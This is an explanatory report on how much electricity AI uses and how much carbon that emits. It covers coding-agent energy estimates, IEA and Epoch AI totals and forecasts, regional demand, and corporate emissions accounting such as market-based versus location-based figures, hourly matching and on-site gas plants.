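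The agent figure comes from one heavy user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. He analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. That is about 2.8 million tokens per prompt, compared with around a thousand for an ordinary chat exchange.

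The logs record tokens but not energy. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy per token by working backwards from figures for an ordinary chatbot query. Applying his rates to Hausfather's average prompt gives:

| Tokens | Number per prompt | Wh per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text the agent reads again | 2.7 million | 39 | 105 Wh |
| New input | 0.1 million | 390 | 39 Wh |
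| Output | 0.011 million | 1,950 | 21 Wh |
| Total | 2.8 million | | 165 Wh |

Hausfather's central estimate, which uses a different set of rates, is 150 Wh. The weakest input in both calculations is the energy needed to reread earlier text. At each step, the agent rereads everything it has done so far. The system caches its earlier processing, so rereading takes less energy than reading new text, but no provider discloses how much less. Hausfather assumes it takes 10% as much, because Anthropic charges 10% of the normal price for it. Varying that share from 1% to 25% produces most of his range of 60 to 290 Wh.

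People also use agents very differently. Couch's median session used 41 Wh and 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's used about 600 Wh and ten million tokens. Energy per token was nearly the same, so almost all of the 15-fold difference in energy comes from how much work each man gave the agent. Hausfather says his use is probably far above average.

Researchers have studied smaller agents more directly. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that an agent running on a 30-billion-parameter model used about 3.0 Wh on each coding task it failed, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed question that required web research. The coding tasks took up to 50 or 60 model calls. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares several agent designs on software tasks and finds that energy use generally rises with the complexity of the design, usually with a large increase when several agents work together. Neither result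 can be used as an estimate for a frontier agent, but both confirm that the number of steps strongly affects energy use.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning task. Runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often, although that may be partly because harder problems take more tokens.

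### Why efficiency has not reduced total use

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Google reports a 33-fold drop for its median text prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which multiply to nearly the full drop. The energy efficiency of chips improves much more slowly, by about 40% a year.

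Google's drop in energy per prompt is real but probably steeper than the general trend. It implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than 25 times Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for ChatGPT, so Google seems to have started from an unusually high level. The median also depends on which model handles the middle prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model would lower it even if the larger models became no more efficient.

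People are using AI more, and for more demanding tasks. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, and that larger models have added more energy use than better hardware and software have saved. According to the IEA, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the energy per task fell tenfold over the same period for everything they did, they must have done about 15 times as much work.

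A modest shift toward long reasoning queries can cancel a large gain in efficiency. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that if 10% of a billion daily queries became long reasoning queries, demand would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 GWh a day. Improvements that companies have already begun to adopt or could soon adopt would reduce that to 0.8 GWh. In the high-use scenario, Garland and Heneghan's university would need a 17-fold gain in efficiency by 2030 to keep its electricity use at the current level.

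At the IEA's tenfold annual rate, that would take less than a year and a half. It would take more than two and a half years for a 150 Wh coding task to use as little energy as a short chatbot answer does now, and only if the task did not grow in the meantime.

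## How much electricity does AI use in total, and how fast is that growing?

Nobody directly measures how much electricity AI uses worldwide, so researchers estimate it either by counting chips and buildings or by modelling the whole data-centre industry. The two methods give broadly similar totals for 2025, both far higher than chatbot messages alone could account for.

### Counting chips and buildings

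Epoch AI bases its figure of 30 GW for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 on sales by the five largest makers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For each type of chip, it multiplies the number sold by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, the network and the building. Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue and prices, according to the *Methodology* for its chip data.

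This method leaves out smaller chipmakers such as Groq and Cerebras, though Epoch AI doubts they would change the result much. It also counts every chip as running at full power, including chips not yet installed.

Epoch AI also uses satellite images to estimate the power of the computers in large AI data centres. These buildings produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and estimate the computers' power from that. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

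The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the satellite database describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that researchers first estimated at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of the electrical power a site's computing equipment needs to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

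In late 2026 the database covered 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. If they also account for 46% of the power, the world total is about 44 GW, but the interval gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. This range is too wide to show how much capacity has grown since the end of 2025. The method misses many sites below 100 MW, and some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans.

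### Modelling the whole industry

The IEA instead models all data centres, using industry projections of server shipments as its main input. This covers the small sites and ordinary servers that Epoch AI's methods miss. But shipment figures don't show what people use the servers for, and the IEA acknowledges that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often or how intensively people use AI.

| Electricity use, TWh | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, projected |
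|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 103 | 155 | 465 |
| Other data centres | 312 | 330 | 485 |
| All data centres | 415 | 485 | 950 |
| Share of world consumption | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The projections date from April 2026. The 465 TWh figure comes from Jones (2026), *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, and the 2024 figure for AI-focused data centres is calculated from their 50% growth in 2025. The 2025 share is based on world consumption of 28,600 TWh, from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). It is slightly above the usual 1.5% because consumption excludes power stations' own use and grid losses. The 2030 share is based on an IEA forecast of 33,600 TWh, reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

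Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of 70 TWh, while world electricity use grew by 3%. AI-focused sites accounted for about three-quarters of the data-centre increase. Data centres as a whole accounted for only about 8% of the growth in world electricity use that year.

Estimates differ even for recent years. In *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues cite an assessment that all data centres used 230 TWh in 2023, little more than half the IEA's figure for 2024. They also cite Wijnhoven and Paccou's estimate of 100 TWh for AI alone in 2025. IO+ reports that the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated up to 82 TWh.

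### Do the two methods agree?

Comparing the chip count with the IEA's 155 TWh requires allowing for the chips that companies bought during 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled that year. Because chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, the total power they need probably slightly more than doubled, from about 14 GW to 30 GW.

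| Step | Electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 30 GW at full power all year | 263 TWh |
| Average of 14 and 30 GW, or 22 GW | 193 TWh |
| Chips start work three months after sale, so 18 GW | 158 TWh |
| Sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average | 95–126 TWh |

The three-month delay is Epoch AI's reference assumption. If companies had switched on every chip as soon as they bought it, the range would be 116–154 TWh.

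The IEA's estimate is therefore somewhat higher than the one based on chip counts, but the two are close, given how rough both are. Part of the gap may come from ordinary servers and storage inside AI-focused buildings. A reasonable range for AI's electricity use in 2025 is about 80 to 155 TWh, with the IEA's estimate at the top.

### The missing electricity

ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day, and an average text prompt uses about 0.42 Wh, according to *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* (Chua, 2026), which covers a United Nations University study.

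2.5 billion × 0.42 Wh × 365 days = 383 GWh a year

That is 0.38 TWh, or about 0.25% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Even if AI used only 82 TWh, the share would be less than 0.5%. Using 155 TWh on prompts of this size would take about a trillion prompts a day, or more than 120 per person on Earth.

Undercounting heavy prompts can't account for the whole gap. Even multiplying 0.38 TWh by 15, the largest correction in the model of Australian universities, gives only 5.7 TWh.

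OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.6 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it averaged 1.25 GW in 2025 and drew 60–80% of that, it used about 7–9 TWh. ChatGPT's text prompts would then account for about 5% of OpenAI's electricity. The remainder went to uses such as training, experiments, image and video generation, coding agents and serving other businesses, but there is no public breakdown. The total excludes OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add about 25% to OpenAI's computing.

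OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10–15%. Epoch AI estimates that the first three companies together had 20–30%, and that the Google and Meta laboratories had roughly another 15%. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially weak because both companies divide their chips between frontier models and other work.

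Much of that other work has nothing to do with chatbots. Meta uses large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements to show people on Instagram, and outside estimates suggest that these recommendation systems used about half of its AI computing in mid-2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers as well as companies using Gemini. Smaller developers, people running open models, and systems for images, biology and robotics also need chips. Epoch AI doesn't divide the remainder among them.

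| Use | Size in 2025 | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT text prompts | 0.4 TWh | Fairly well: a prompt count and an estimate of energy per prompt |
| Everything else in OpenAI's data centres | 6–8 TWh | Total capacity disclosed, but not its uses |
| Four other leading developers | Roughly 25–30% of AI computing at year's end | Poorly: outside estimates, weakest for Google and Meta |
| All other AI | More than half of AI computing | Very poorly: no breakdown |

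A company's share of computing can differ from its share of electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's estimated 7–9 TWh is about 5% of 155 TWh, well below its share of computing at the end of 2025. Its capacity also tripled during the year, so its average share of computing was lower than its year-end share.

Inference is often said to take 80–90% of AI's electricity, a figure IO+ attributes to researchers who spoke to journalists at *MIT Technology Review*. *The IEA Weighs in*, an article by a peer reviewer of the IEA's 2025 report, says the agency also finds that inference now clearly outweighs training. The 80–90% figure is plausible if inference includes recommendation systems and all the other models that companies run, but the prompt calculation rules out chat messages alone using that much.

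Agents could account for much more of AI's electricity use in future. Ten million people using coding agents as heavily as Hausfather, whose prompts averaged about 150 Wh each, would need roughly 11 TWh a year. The IEA's projected growth depends on uses like this. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, reports that simple text takes so little energy that data centres' current electricity supply could generate more than all the world's adults could read.

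### How past forecasts did

Between 2010 and 2017, data centres' electricity use stayed roughly flat even though demand for their services grew exponentially, because companies moved work from small, inefficient server rooms to very large facilities, used less energy for cooling, and bought better hardware. Forecasters who extrapolated from demand without allowing enough for these efficiency gains greatly overestimated electricity use. The most extreme projection that Fan and colleagues show is almost 8,000 TWh, more than a quarter of all the electricity the world used in 2025, although reviewers treat it as an exploratory outlier.

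Efficiency then stopped keeping up, and electricity use began to rise sharply around 2017. The IEA puts average growth at 12% a year in the five years to 2024. According to one recent assessment, strong efficiency policies could hold data centres to 250–370 TWh in 2030. By the IEA's count, their use had passed that range before the end of 2025, although the assessment started from a much lower estimate of current use.

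The IEA's short-term record is good so far. Growth in 2025 matched the projection it made that April, and a year later it raised its 2030 forecast only slightly, from 945 to 950 TWh. But one accurate year is limited evidence that a forecast five years ahead will hold. Fan and colleagues consider shipments a sound basis for short-term forecasts but warn that longer projections made during a boom can reflect a "hype cycle".

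### Will data centres use 950 TWh in 2030?

The IEA's 2025 report gives four cases for 2035. The total for the central case is from Fan and colleagues.

| Case | Main assumption | All data centres in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | AI spreads more slowly and local shortages delay construction | about 700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | the same demand, with faster gains in efficiency | about 970 TWh |
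| Base | the central projection | about 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | AI spreads faster and supply problems ease | more than 1,700 TWh |

In April 2026 the IEA scaled back its Lift-Off case for the next few years because of shortages, but said demand after 2030 could be higher than it had expected. New orders take about five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers (which change the voltage of electricity) and one to two for high-end memory, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, so the building may be ready before its power equipment arrives.

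Developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants to serve data centres by 2030. To make the supply reliable, developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the site needs. They are also competing for scarce turbines.

Other forecasts are considerably higher than the IEA's. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI predicted that AI power capacity in the United States would rise from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*. Ostrovsky suggests 100 GW if current trends continue. RAND estimated that AI would need up to 327 GW worldwide, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

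| Forecast for 2030 | Covers | Published figure | Electricity, at 60–80% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | AI-focused data centres worldwide | 465 TWh | 465 TWh |
| Wijnhoven and Paccou | AI worldwide | 510–880 TWh | 510–880 TWh |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | AI in the US | more than 50 GW | more than 260–350 TWh |
| Ostrovsky | AI in the US | up to 100 GW | 530–700 TWh |
| RAND | AI worldwide | up to 327 GW | 1,700–2,300 TWh |

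The IEA's projection of 465 TWh would require average growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. It corresponds to 66–88 GW of capacity running at 60–80%. The chips sold by the end of 2025 needed 30 GW, of which buyers added about 16 GW during 2025. If they kept adding 16 GW a year, the total would reach 110 GW by the end of 2030, or 96 GW if they retired every chip sold before 2025. The IEA's figure therefore seems to imply that yearly additions, measured in power, will fall.

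Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because chips are becoming more efficient, the power needed for each quarter's additions grows more slowly, by about 1.8-fold a year. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. If all that money went on AI data centres, at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 13 GW of new capacity in 2025 and 23 GW in 2026. OpenAI alone expects to have at least 10 GW in 2027.

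This growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, and limits on funding may slow it further. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and this spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. A forecast like RAND's assumes that exponential growth continues despite all these limits, so it is better read as an upper bound.

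The IEA's projection for AI-focused data centres still looks more likely to be too low than too high. It could prove right mainly if investment falls or shortages leave many chips without power. The comparison is inexact because some AI chips run in ordinary data centres and the 16 GW is inferred from growth in computing power, but the gap is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

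### Projections to 2050

Few researchers have made projections beyond 2035. Fan and colleagues, at Oxford and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, extended the IEA's 2030 figures to 2050 under five standard scenarios that climate researchers use for population, income and technology.

The paper measured how data centres' electricity use had changed as countries became more digital, using a UN index of online government services, telecommunications and education. In the efficient years of the 2010s, a 1% rise in the index went with a 0.5% fall in electricity use. In 2020–2024, it went with a 7.5% rise. The paper used these two rates as the lower and upper bounds for the future and applied them to the expected rise of the index in each region.

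Their headline range for 2050 is 1,800 to 5,000 TWh. The middle scenario gives about 2,500 TWh, almost 5% of projected world electricity demand, but its own range of 770 to 4,300 TWh starts well below the headline range. At 770 TWh, data centres would use less electricity in 2050 than the IEA expects them to use in 2030.

The relationship is based on only a few regions and two short periods, and Fan and colleagues present it as a way to build scenarios, not as a statistical test. Their most useful result is that the main source of uncertainty differs by region. In North America and Europe, whether efficiency keeps pace with demand matters more than how the wider economy develops. In Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, economic growth and the spread of digital services matter more.

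### Where data centres use the electricity

The IEA expects the United States and China to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use between 2024 and 2030.

| Region | Growth, 2024–2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 240 TWh | 130% |
| China | 175 TWh | 170% |
| Europe | more than 45 TWh | 70% |
| Japan | 15 TWh | 80% |

These figures cover all data centres, but the gap between the two leading countries is probably wider for frontier AI. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

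Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can account for a large share of the growth in one country's demand. The IEA projects that they will account for almost half of the increase in US electricity demand to 2030, more than half in Japan and up to a fifth in Malaysia. It also projects that demand from data centres in Southeast Asia will more than double, partly because of the cluster around Singapore and southern Malaysia.

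In 2024, data centres in the United States used about 540 kWh per resident, while those in Africa used less than 1 kWh. The IEA expects this to rise to more than 1,200 kWh per person in the United States and slightly less than 2 kWh in Africa by 2030. South Africa is well above the rest of the continent, at more than 25 kWh. These figures count electricity where the data centre is located, so a Kenyan's question to a chatbot running in Texas adds to the US total. Chua reports that at the end of 2025 only 32 countries had data centres specialising in AI, and most of Africa and South America had none.

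## How much carbon does AI's electricity emit?

Generating AI's electricity probably emitted between 29 and 56 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, assuming the grids that supplied it were as carbon-intensive as those that supply data centres in general. Companies can report far lower emissions for the same electricity, because accounting rules let them count the clean power they have contracted for instead of the power their local grid supplied. For a single large site, the choice of method can change the emissions figure by a factor of 10,000.

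### Location-based and market-based emissions

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel a company burns itself and gases that leak from its equipment. Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain and its customers' use of its products.

Companies report Scope 2 emissions in two ways. Location-based emissions are the electricity used at each site multiplied by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based emissions depend on the company's contracts and certificates. A certificate gives its owner the sole right to claim one megawatt-hour from a source such as a wind farm. Some companies get certificates through long-term contracts that help a developer finance a new plant. Others buy them separately ("unbundled"), often from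 plants that have been running for years.

Certificates change who can claim clean electricity but not how much there is. If one customer claims a wind farm's output, the other customers on that grid should count their electricity as a dirtier "residual mix". Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, notes that comprehensive figures for the residual mix exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, two customers may count the same clean electricity, so adding up every company's market-based emissions would understate the total.

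### One site, six answers

Microsoft's data centres at Boydton, Virginia, used 3.11 TWh in the year to June 2025, an average of 355 MW and more than any other location in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). The company doesn't give emissions for individual sites. Its North American operations used 20.9 TWh, which caused 6.27 million tonnes of location-based emissions, or 300 g per kWh. Their market-based emissions were only 1,232 tonnes, or 0.06 g per kWh. Applying these averages and some national ones to Boydton gives:

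| Method | g per kWh | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based, yearly matching | 0.06 | 184 |
| Market-based, hourly matching (70% covered) | 90 | 280,000 |
| Location-based, Microsoft's North American average | 300 | 935,000 |
| Average US generation | 373 | 1.16 million |
| On-site gas | 490 | 1.53 million |
| Marginal US generation | 637 | 1.98 million |

With yearly matching, solar power generated on a June afternoon can count toward the electricity a server uses on a December night. Hourly matching counts only clean power generated in the same hour that the company uses electricity. The 70% in the table is an illustrative assumption, and the other 30% is counted at 300 g per kWh.

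An average emissions rate divides a grid's emissions among its customers so that their shares add up to the total, which makes it the right choice for an inventory. A marginal rate estimates how much a data center adds to emissions, so it is better in principle for deciding whether to build one, although today's marginal rate leaves out the power plants that utilities will build later.

The 184 tonnes reflects Microsoft's electricity contracts, although the servers ran on whatever the local grid supplied. Those contracts still help reduce emissions if they paid for additional clean power, meaning low-carbon generation that would not have been built without the buyer, but the market-based figure can't show whether they did.

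The region where a company runs a computation can affect emissions much more than the time of day. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which the choice of region changed the emissions from one training job by a factor of 3.7, while the time of day changed them by up to 8%.

### Google's 0.03 grams

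Google reports that its median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh and emits 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 0.023 g to electricity and 0.010 g to other sources, mostly hardware manufacturing. Dividing total emissions by energy use gives 125 g per kWh, a third of the US average, but this overstates the carbon intensity of the electricity because the total includes those other sources. The 0.023 g is calculated from Google's market-based average for 2024, 94 g per kWh. Its location-based average was 345 g per kWh.

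| Carbon intensity used | Electricity, g | With hardware, g |
|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based (94 g per kWh) | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Google, location-based (345 g per kWh) | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| US average (373 g per kWh) | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| US marginal (637 g per kWh) | 0.153 | 0.163 |

At the average intensity of the US grid, the prompt emits about 0.10 g, three times the published figure. Google's contracts account for nearly all of the gap, because the grids that supply its data centres are only slightly cleaner than the US average.

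The contracts also account for part of the improvement Google reports. Elsworth and colleagues found that electricity emissions per median prompt fell 47-fold in a year. Most of that came from a 33-fold drop in energy per prompt, but market-based intensity also fell, from 135 to 94 g per kWh. Location-based intensity fell only from 366 to 345 g per kWh, and using it instead would have put the drop in emissions at about 35-fold.

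Even at the higher figures, one person's prompts emit very little. Ten median prompts a day at 0.10 g each would emit 365 g a year, while the electricity used by an average American home emits about 4.8 tonnes a year.

### What the largest companies reported in 2026

The table gives Scope 2 emissions in millions of tonnes. Google's figures come from Ernst & Young's review of Alphabet, Amazon's from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the company, and Microsoft's from its fact sheet. Meta's figures are for the previous year and come from Meta (2025). The last column gives the latest yearly increase in each company's total emissions, from *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026).

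| Company | Scope 2 period | Location-based | Market-based | Rise in total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 16% |
| Google | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 18% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 25% |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 45% (in 2025) |

The four companies' location-based emissions come to about 55 million tonnes and their market-based emissions to about 9 million. Both totals cover all the electricity the companies use, not just the electricity used for AI. Amazon's figures include its warehouses, and the company doesn't report its cloud business separately, according to Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability.

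Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025 while its market-based electricity emissions fell 3%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Clean-energy contracts reduced its reported emissions by 93% in North America but by only 16% in the Asia-Pacific region, which accounts for two-thirds of the remaining emissions. Alphabet reports that 100% of its electricity came from renewable sources, but it calculates that figure from worldwide annual totals of purchases and use, and includes renewable power already on local grids.

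Microsoft's market-based emissions rose tenfold in a year, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its location-based emissions rose by 21%. According to S&P Global (2026), the main reason for the difference is that Microsoft stopped buying unbundled certificates from existing renewable projects. These certificates are a weak basis for claiming clean power, but giving them up made Microsoft's emissions growth look worse than it was. Its total emissions would have risen by about 14% instead of 25% if it had counted location-based electricity in both years.

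Meta said it was "re-evaluating" its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030. Harder reports that the company has contracted more than 30 GW of clean power, but that less than half of it is operating.

In 2025 the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, accused Google of using market-based figures to "obscure real emissions", Computer Weekly reported. The criticism is fair for the power that reaches Google's buildings, although Google publishes location-based figures too. But location-based accounting gives a company no credit for paying for a new wind farm on another grid, even if that wind farm replaces coal.

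### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclose

The three specialist AI companies have disclosed much less. OpenAI has published a figure for the energy an average query uses, but none for its emissions. Anthropic has outside experts analyse its carbon footprint every year, but its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 mentioned this without giving any numbers, as the programmer Simon Willison complained (Willison, in *18 posts tagged “ai-energy-usage”*). Some of the most useful evidence about xAI came from *The Guardian*, which published thermal images of 33 gas turbines giving off heat at the company's Memphis site when the mayor had said that only 15 were in use.

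Some of these companies' emissions appear in other companies' accounts. When OpenAI runs models in Microsoft's data centres, the emissions from the electricity count as Scope 2 for Microsoft and Scope 3 for OpenAI. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to use all the capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre, so its footprint now depends partly on how xAI powers that site.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy each model consumes, but they only have to disclose it to regulators. Llopis-Garcia reports that, as of October 2026, no major provider published its energy use per token, and none of the emissions tools that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers showed figures for individual AI models.

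Customers who want to count the emissions from their AI use often have to estimate them from what they spend. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model. The spending method gives 13.4 tonnes of emissions, while a calculation from tokens and provider data gives 3.2–4.5 tonnes.

### The dispute over hourly matching

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's current rules for purchased electricity date from 2015. A proposed revision, described in its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, would keep both the location-based and market-based reporting methods but tighten them. Companies would have to use the most precise grid data they can get for location-based figures. For market-based claims, they would have to match their electricity use hour by hour with power from somewhere that could plausibly supply the site.

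Supporters want a company's claims to correspond more closely to the power it could be using. A data centre runs all night, so solar contracts alone could no longer bring its reported emissions to zero. The company would need batteries or round-the-clock sources such as nuclear and geothermal. Trellis reports that Google began using hourly certificates in 2025.

Companies including Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric have warned that the tougher rules would slow the corporate shift to clean energy. Other objections concern administration, data management and auditing, and some respondents want hourly matching to be optional. These practical objections are weaker for the largest data-centre operators than for a chain of small shops, since Google has shown that hourly claims are feasible at its scale.

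Hourly matching would also not guarantee any additional clean power. A company could match its electricity use in every hour by contracting with a nuclear plant that has been running for decades.

A working group of about 45 experts spent two years on the proposals, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 (OneStop ESG). GHG Protocol (2025) had expected to finish the text of the main requirements by mid-2026 and publish the complete standard at the end of 2027, but in July 2026 it published the feedback without any revised text (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026).

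GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, told Trellis that the largest group of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard but disagreed about what it should contain. The working group now has to find a compromise for an independent board to approve, and Mohin would not give a timeline. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets criteria for corporate climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now.

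### Gas plants at the data centre

About 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to have its own power generation, and gas would supply nearly three-quarters of that, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. Gas can run at any hour and lets developers avoid waiting for a grid connection, though the IEA doubts that it will always be faster than waiting. Satellite tracking shows that land clearing or construction has begun on about a fifth of the US projects.

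Epoch AI puts gas power at 490 g of CO2 equivalent per kWh, the figure it used for Grok 4. That is 31% above the US grid average, almost four times the figure for upstate New York, and 23% below the US marginal rate, though these comparisons are rough because the grid figures cover only CO2. On-site gas emits more than average grid power, but not clearly more than a grid connection that would increase output from existing coal and gas plants. It emits much more than waiting for additional clean power would.

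The 15–27 GW of on-site gas that the IEA expects by 2030 would emit roughly 23–71 million tonnes a year at 490 g per kWh. This assumes that sites have 30–70% more generating capacity than their maximum demand and draw 60–80% of that maximum on average. Generating the same electricity at the US average carbon intensity would emit 17–54 million tonnes.

On-site generation also changes how emissions are counted, because fuel that a company burns in its own plant falls under Scope 1, which clean-power certificates can't reduce. The accounting is unsettled if another firm owns the plant and sells the power under contract. Harder reports that Ohio regulators have approved a 200 MW gas plant for Meta's data centres. Running at 70% of capacity, it would emit about 600,000 tonnes a year. Meta's entire Scope 1 emissions in 2024 were 47,468 tonnes, according to its *Environmental Data Index* (2025).

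None of these figures includes all the methane that leaks when companies extract and transport gas. Meta is trying to offset part of its share of these leaks by paying for cleaner gas production elsewhere.

### Emissions from making the hardware

Embodied emissions come from making chips, servers and buildings. The French developer Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency on one of the few studies to cover a large model's whole life. The study found that Mistral Large 2 had caused 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent by January 2025, including training and 18 months of use. According to Willison's summary, running the computers for training and inference accounted for 85.5% of this, making and transporting servers for 11%, users' devices for 3%, and data-centre construction for less than 1%.

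Mistral's study doesn't separate training from inference, so it can't show how the balance between them shifts as more people use a model. It puts a 400-token answer at 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent, about 35 times Google's figure for a median prompt. This ratio doesn't measure relative efficiency, because Mistral's figure is for one large model and a fixed answer length, while Google's is for whichever model handles its median prompt and accounts for the company's clean-energy contracts.

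Hardware appears to matter far more in companies' emissions accounts. At Microsoft, capital goods, which include servers and buildings, accounted for 9.04 million tonnes of emissions in the year to June 2025, up 44% and 45% of the company's total. Alphabet reports 8.98 million tonnes for capital goods and a small amount from customers' use of its devices.

Two accounting choices explain much of the difference from Mistral's 11%. First, companies count all the emissions from making a server in the year they buy it, while a life-cycle study spreads them over the years the server runs, so a construction boom inflates the companies' yearly figures. Second, electricity emissions can be market-based or location-based. Hardware and other non-electricity sources make up 30% of Google's emissions per prompt with the market-based method, but only 11% with the location-based one.

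Figures for capital goods are also less certain than those for electricity. Companies meter most of their electricity, but they estimate much of their hardware's impact from models of typical components or from what they paid for it. Data from suppliers and other business partners cover only about 7% of Alphabet's emissions from capital goods.

### World totals, now and in 2030

The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. That implies about 175 million tonnes today. Dividing that by the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 gives 361 g per kWh.

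At that intensity, the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres caused about 56 million tonnes of emissions. The lower estimate of 80 TWh for AI gives 29 million tonnes. Adding hardware emissions in the proportions Mistral found would raise the range to roughly 33–63 million tonnes.

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), gives a much higher projection for data centres, 399 million tonnes in 2030. This seems to contradict the IEA, which expects lower emissions even in 2035. The two projections are easier to compare when each is divided by the IEA's projected electricity use for the same year.

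| Projection | Electricity, TWh | g per kWh | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | 485 | 361 | 175 |
| IEA's 2030 demand, at 2035 intensity | 950 | 292 | 277 |
| IEA's 2030 demand, at 2025 intensity | 950 | 361 | 343 |
| UN University, 2030, if demand is the same | 950 | 420 | 399 |
| IEA, 2035 | 1,200 | 292 | 350 |

If both are based on similar electricity use, the UN University's figure is 16–44% higher than the IEA's numbers imply for 2030, and the whole difference comes from carbon intensity. A figure of 420 g per kWh would make sense if it included emissions from extracting fuel and building power stations, or if it were based on dirtier grids than the IEA expects data centres to use.

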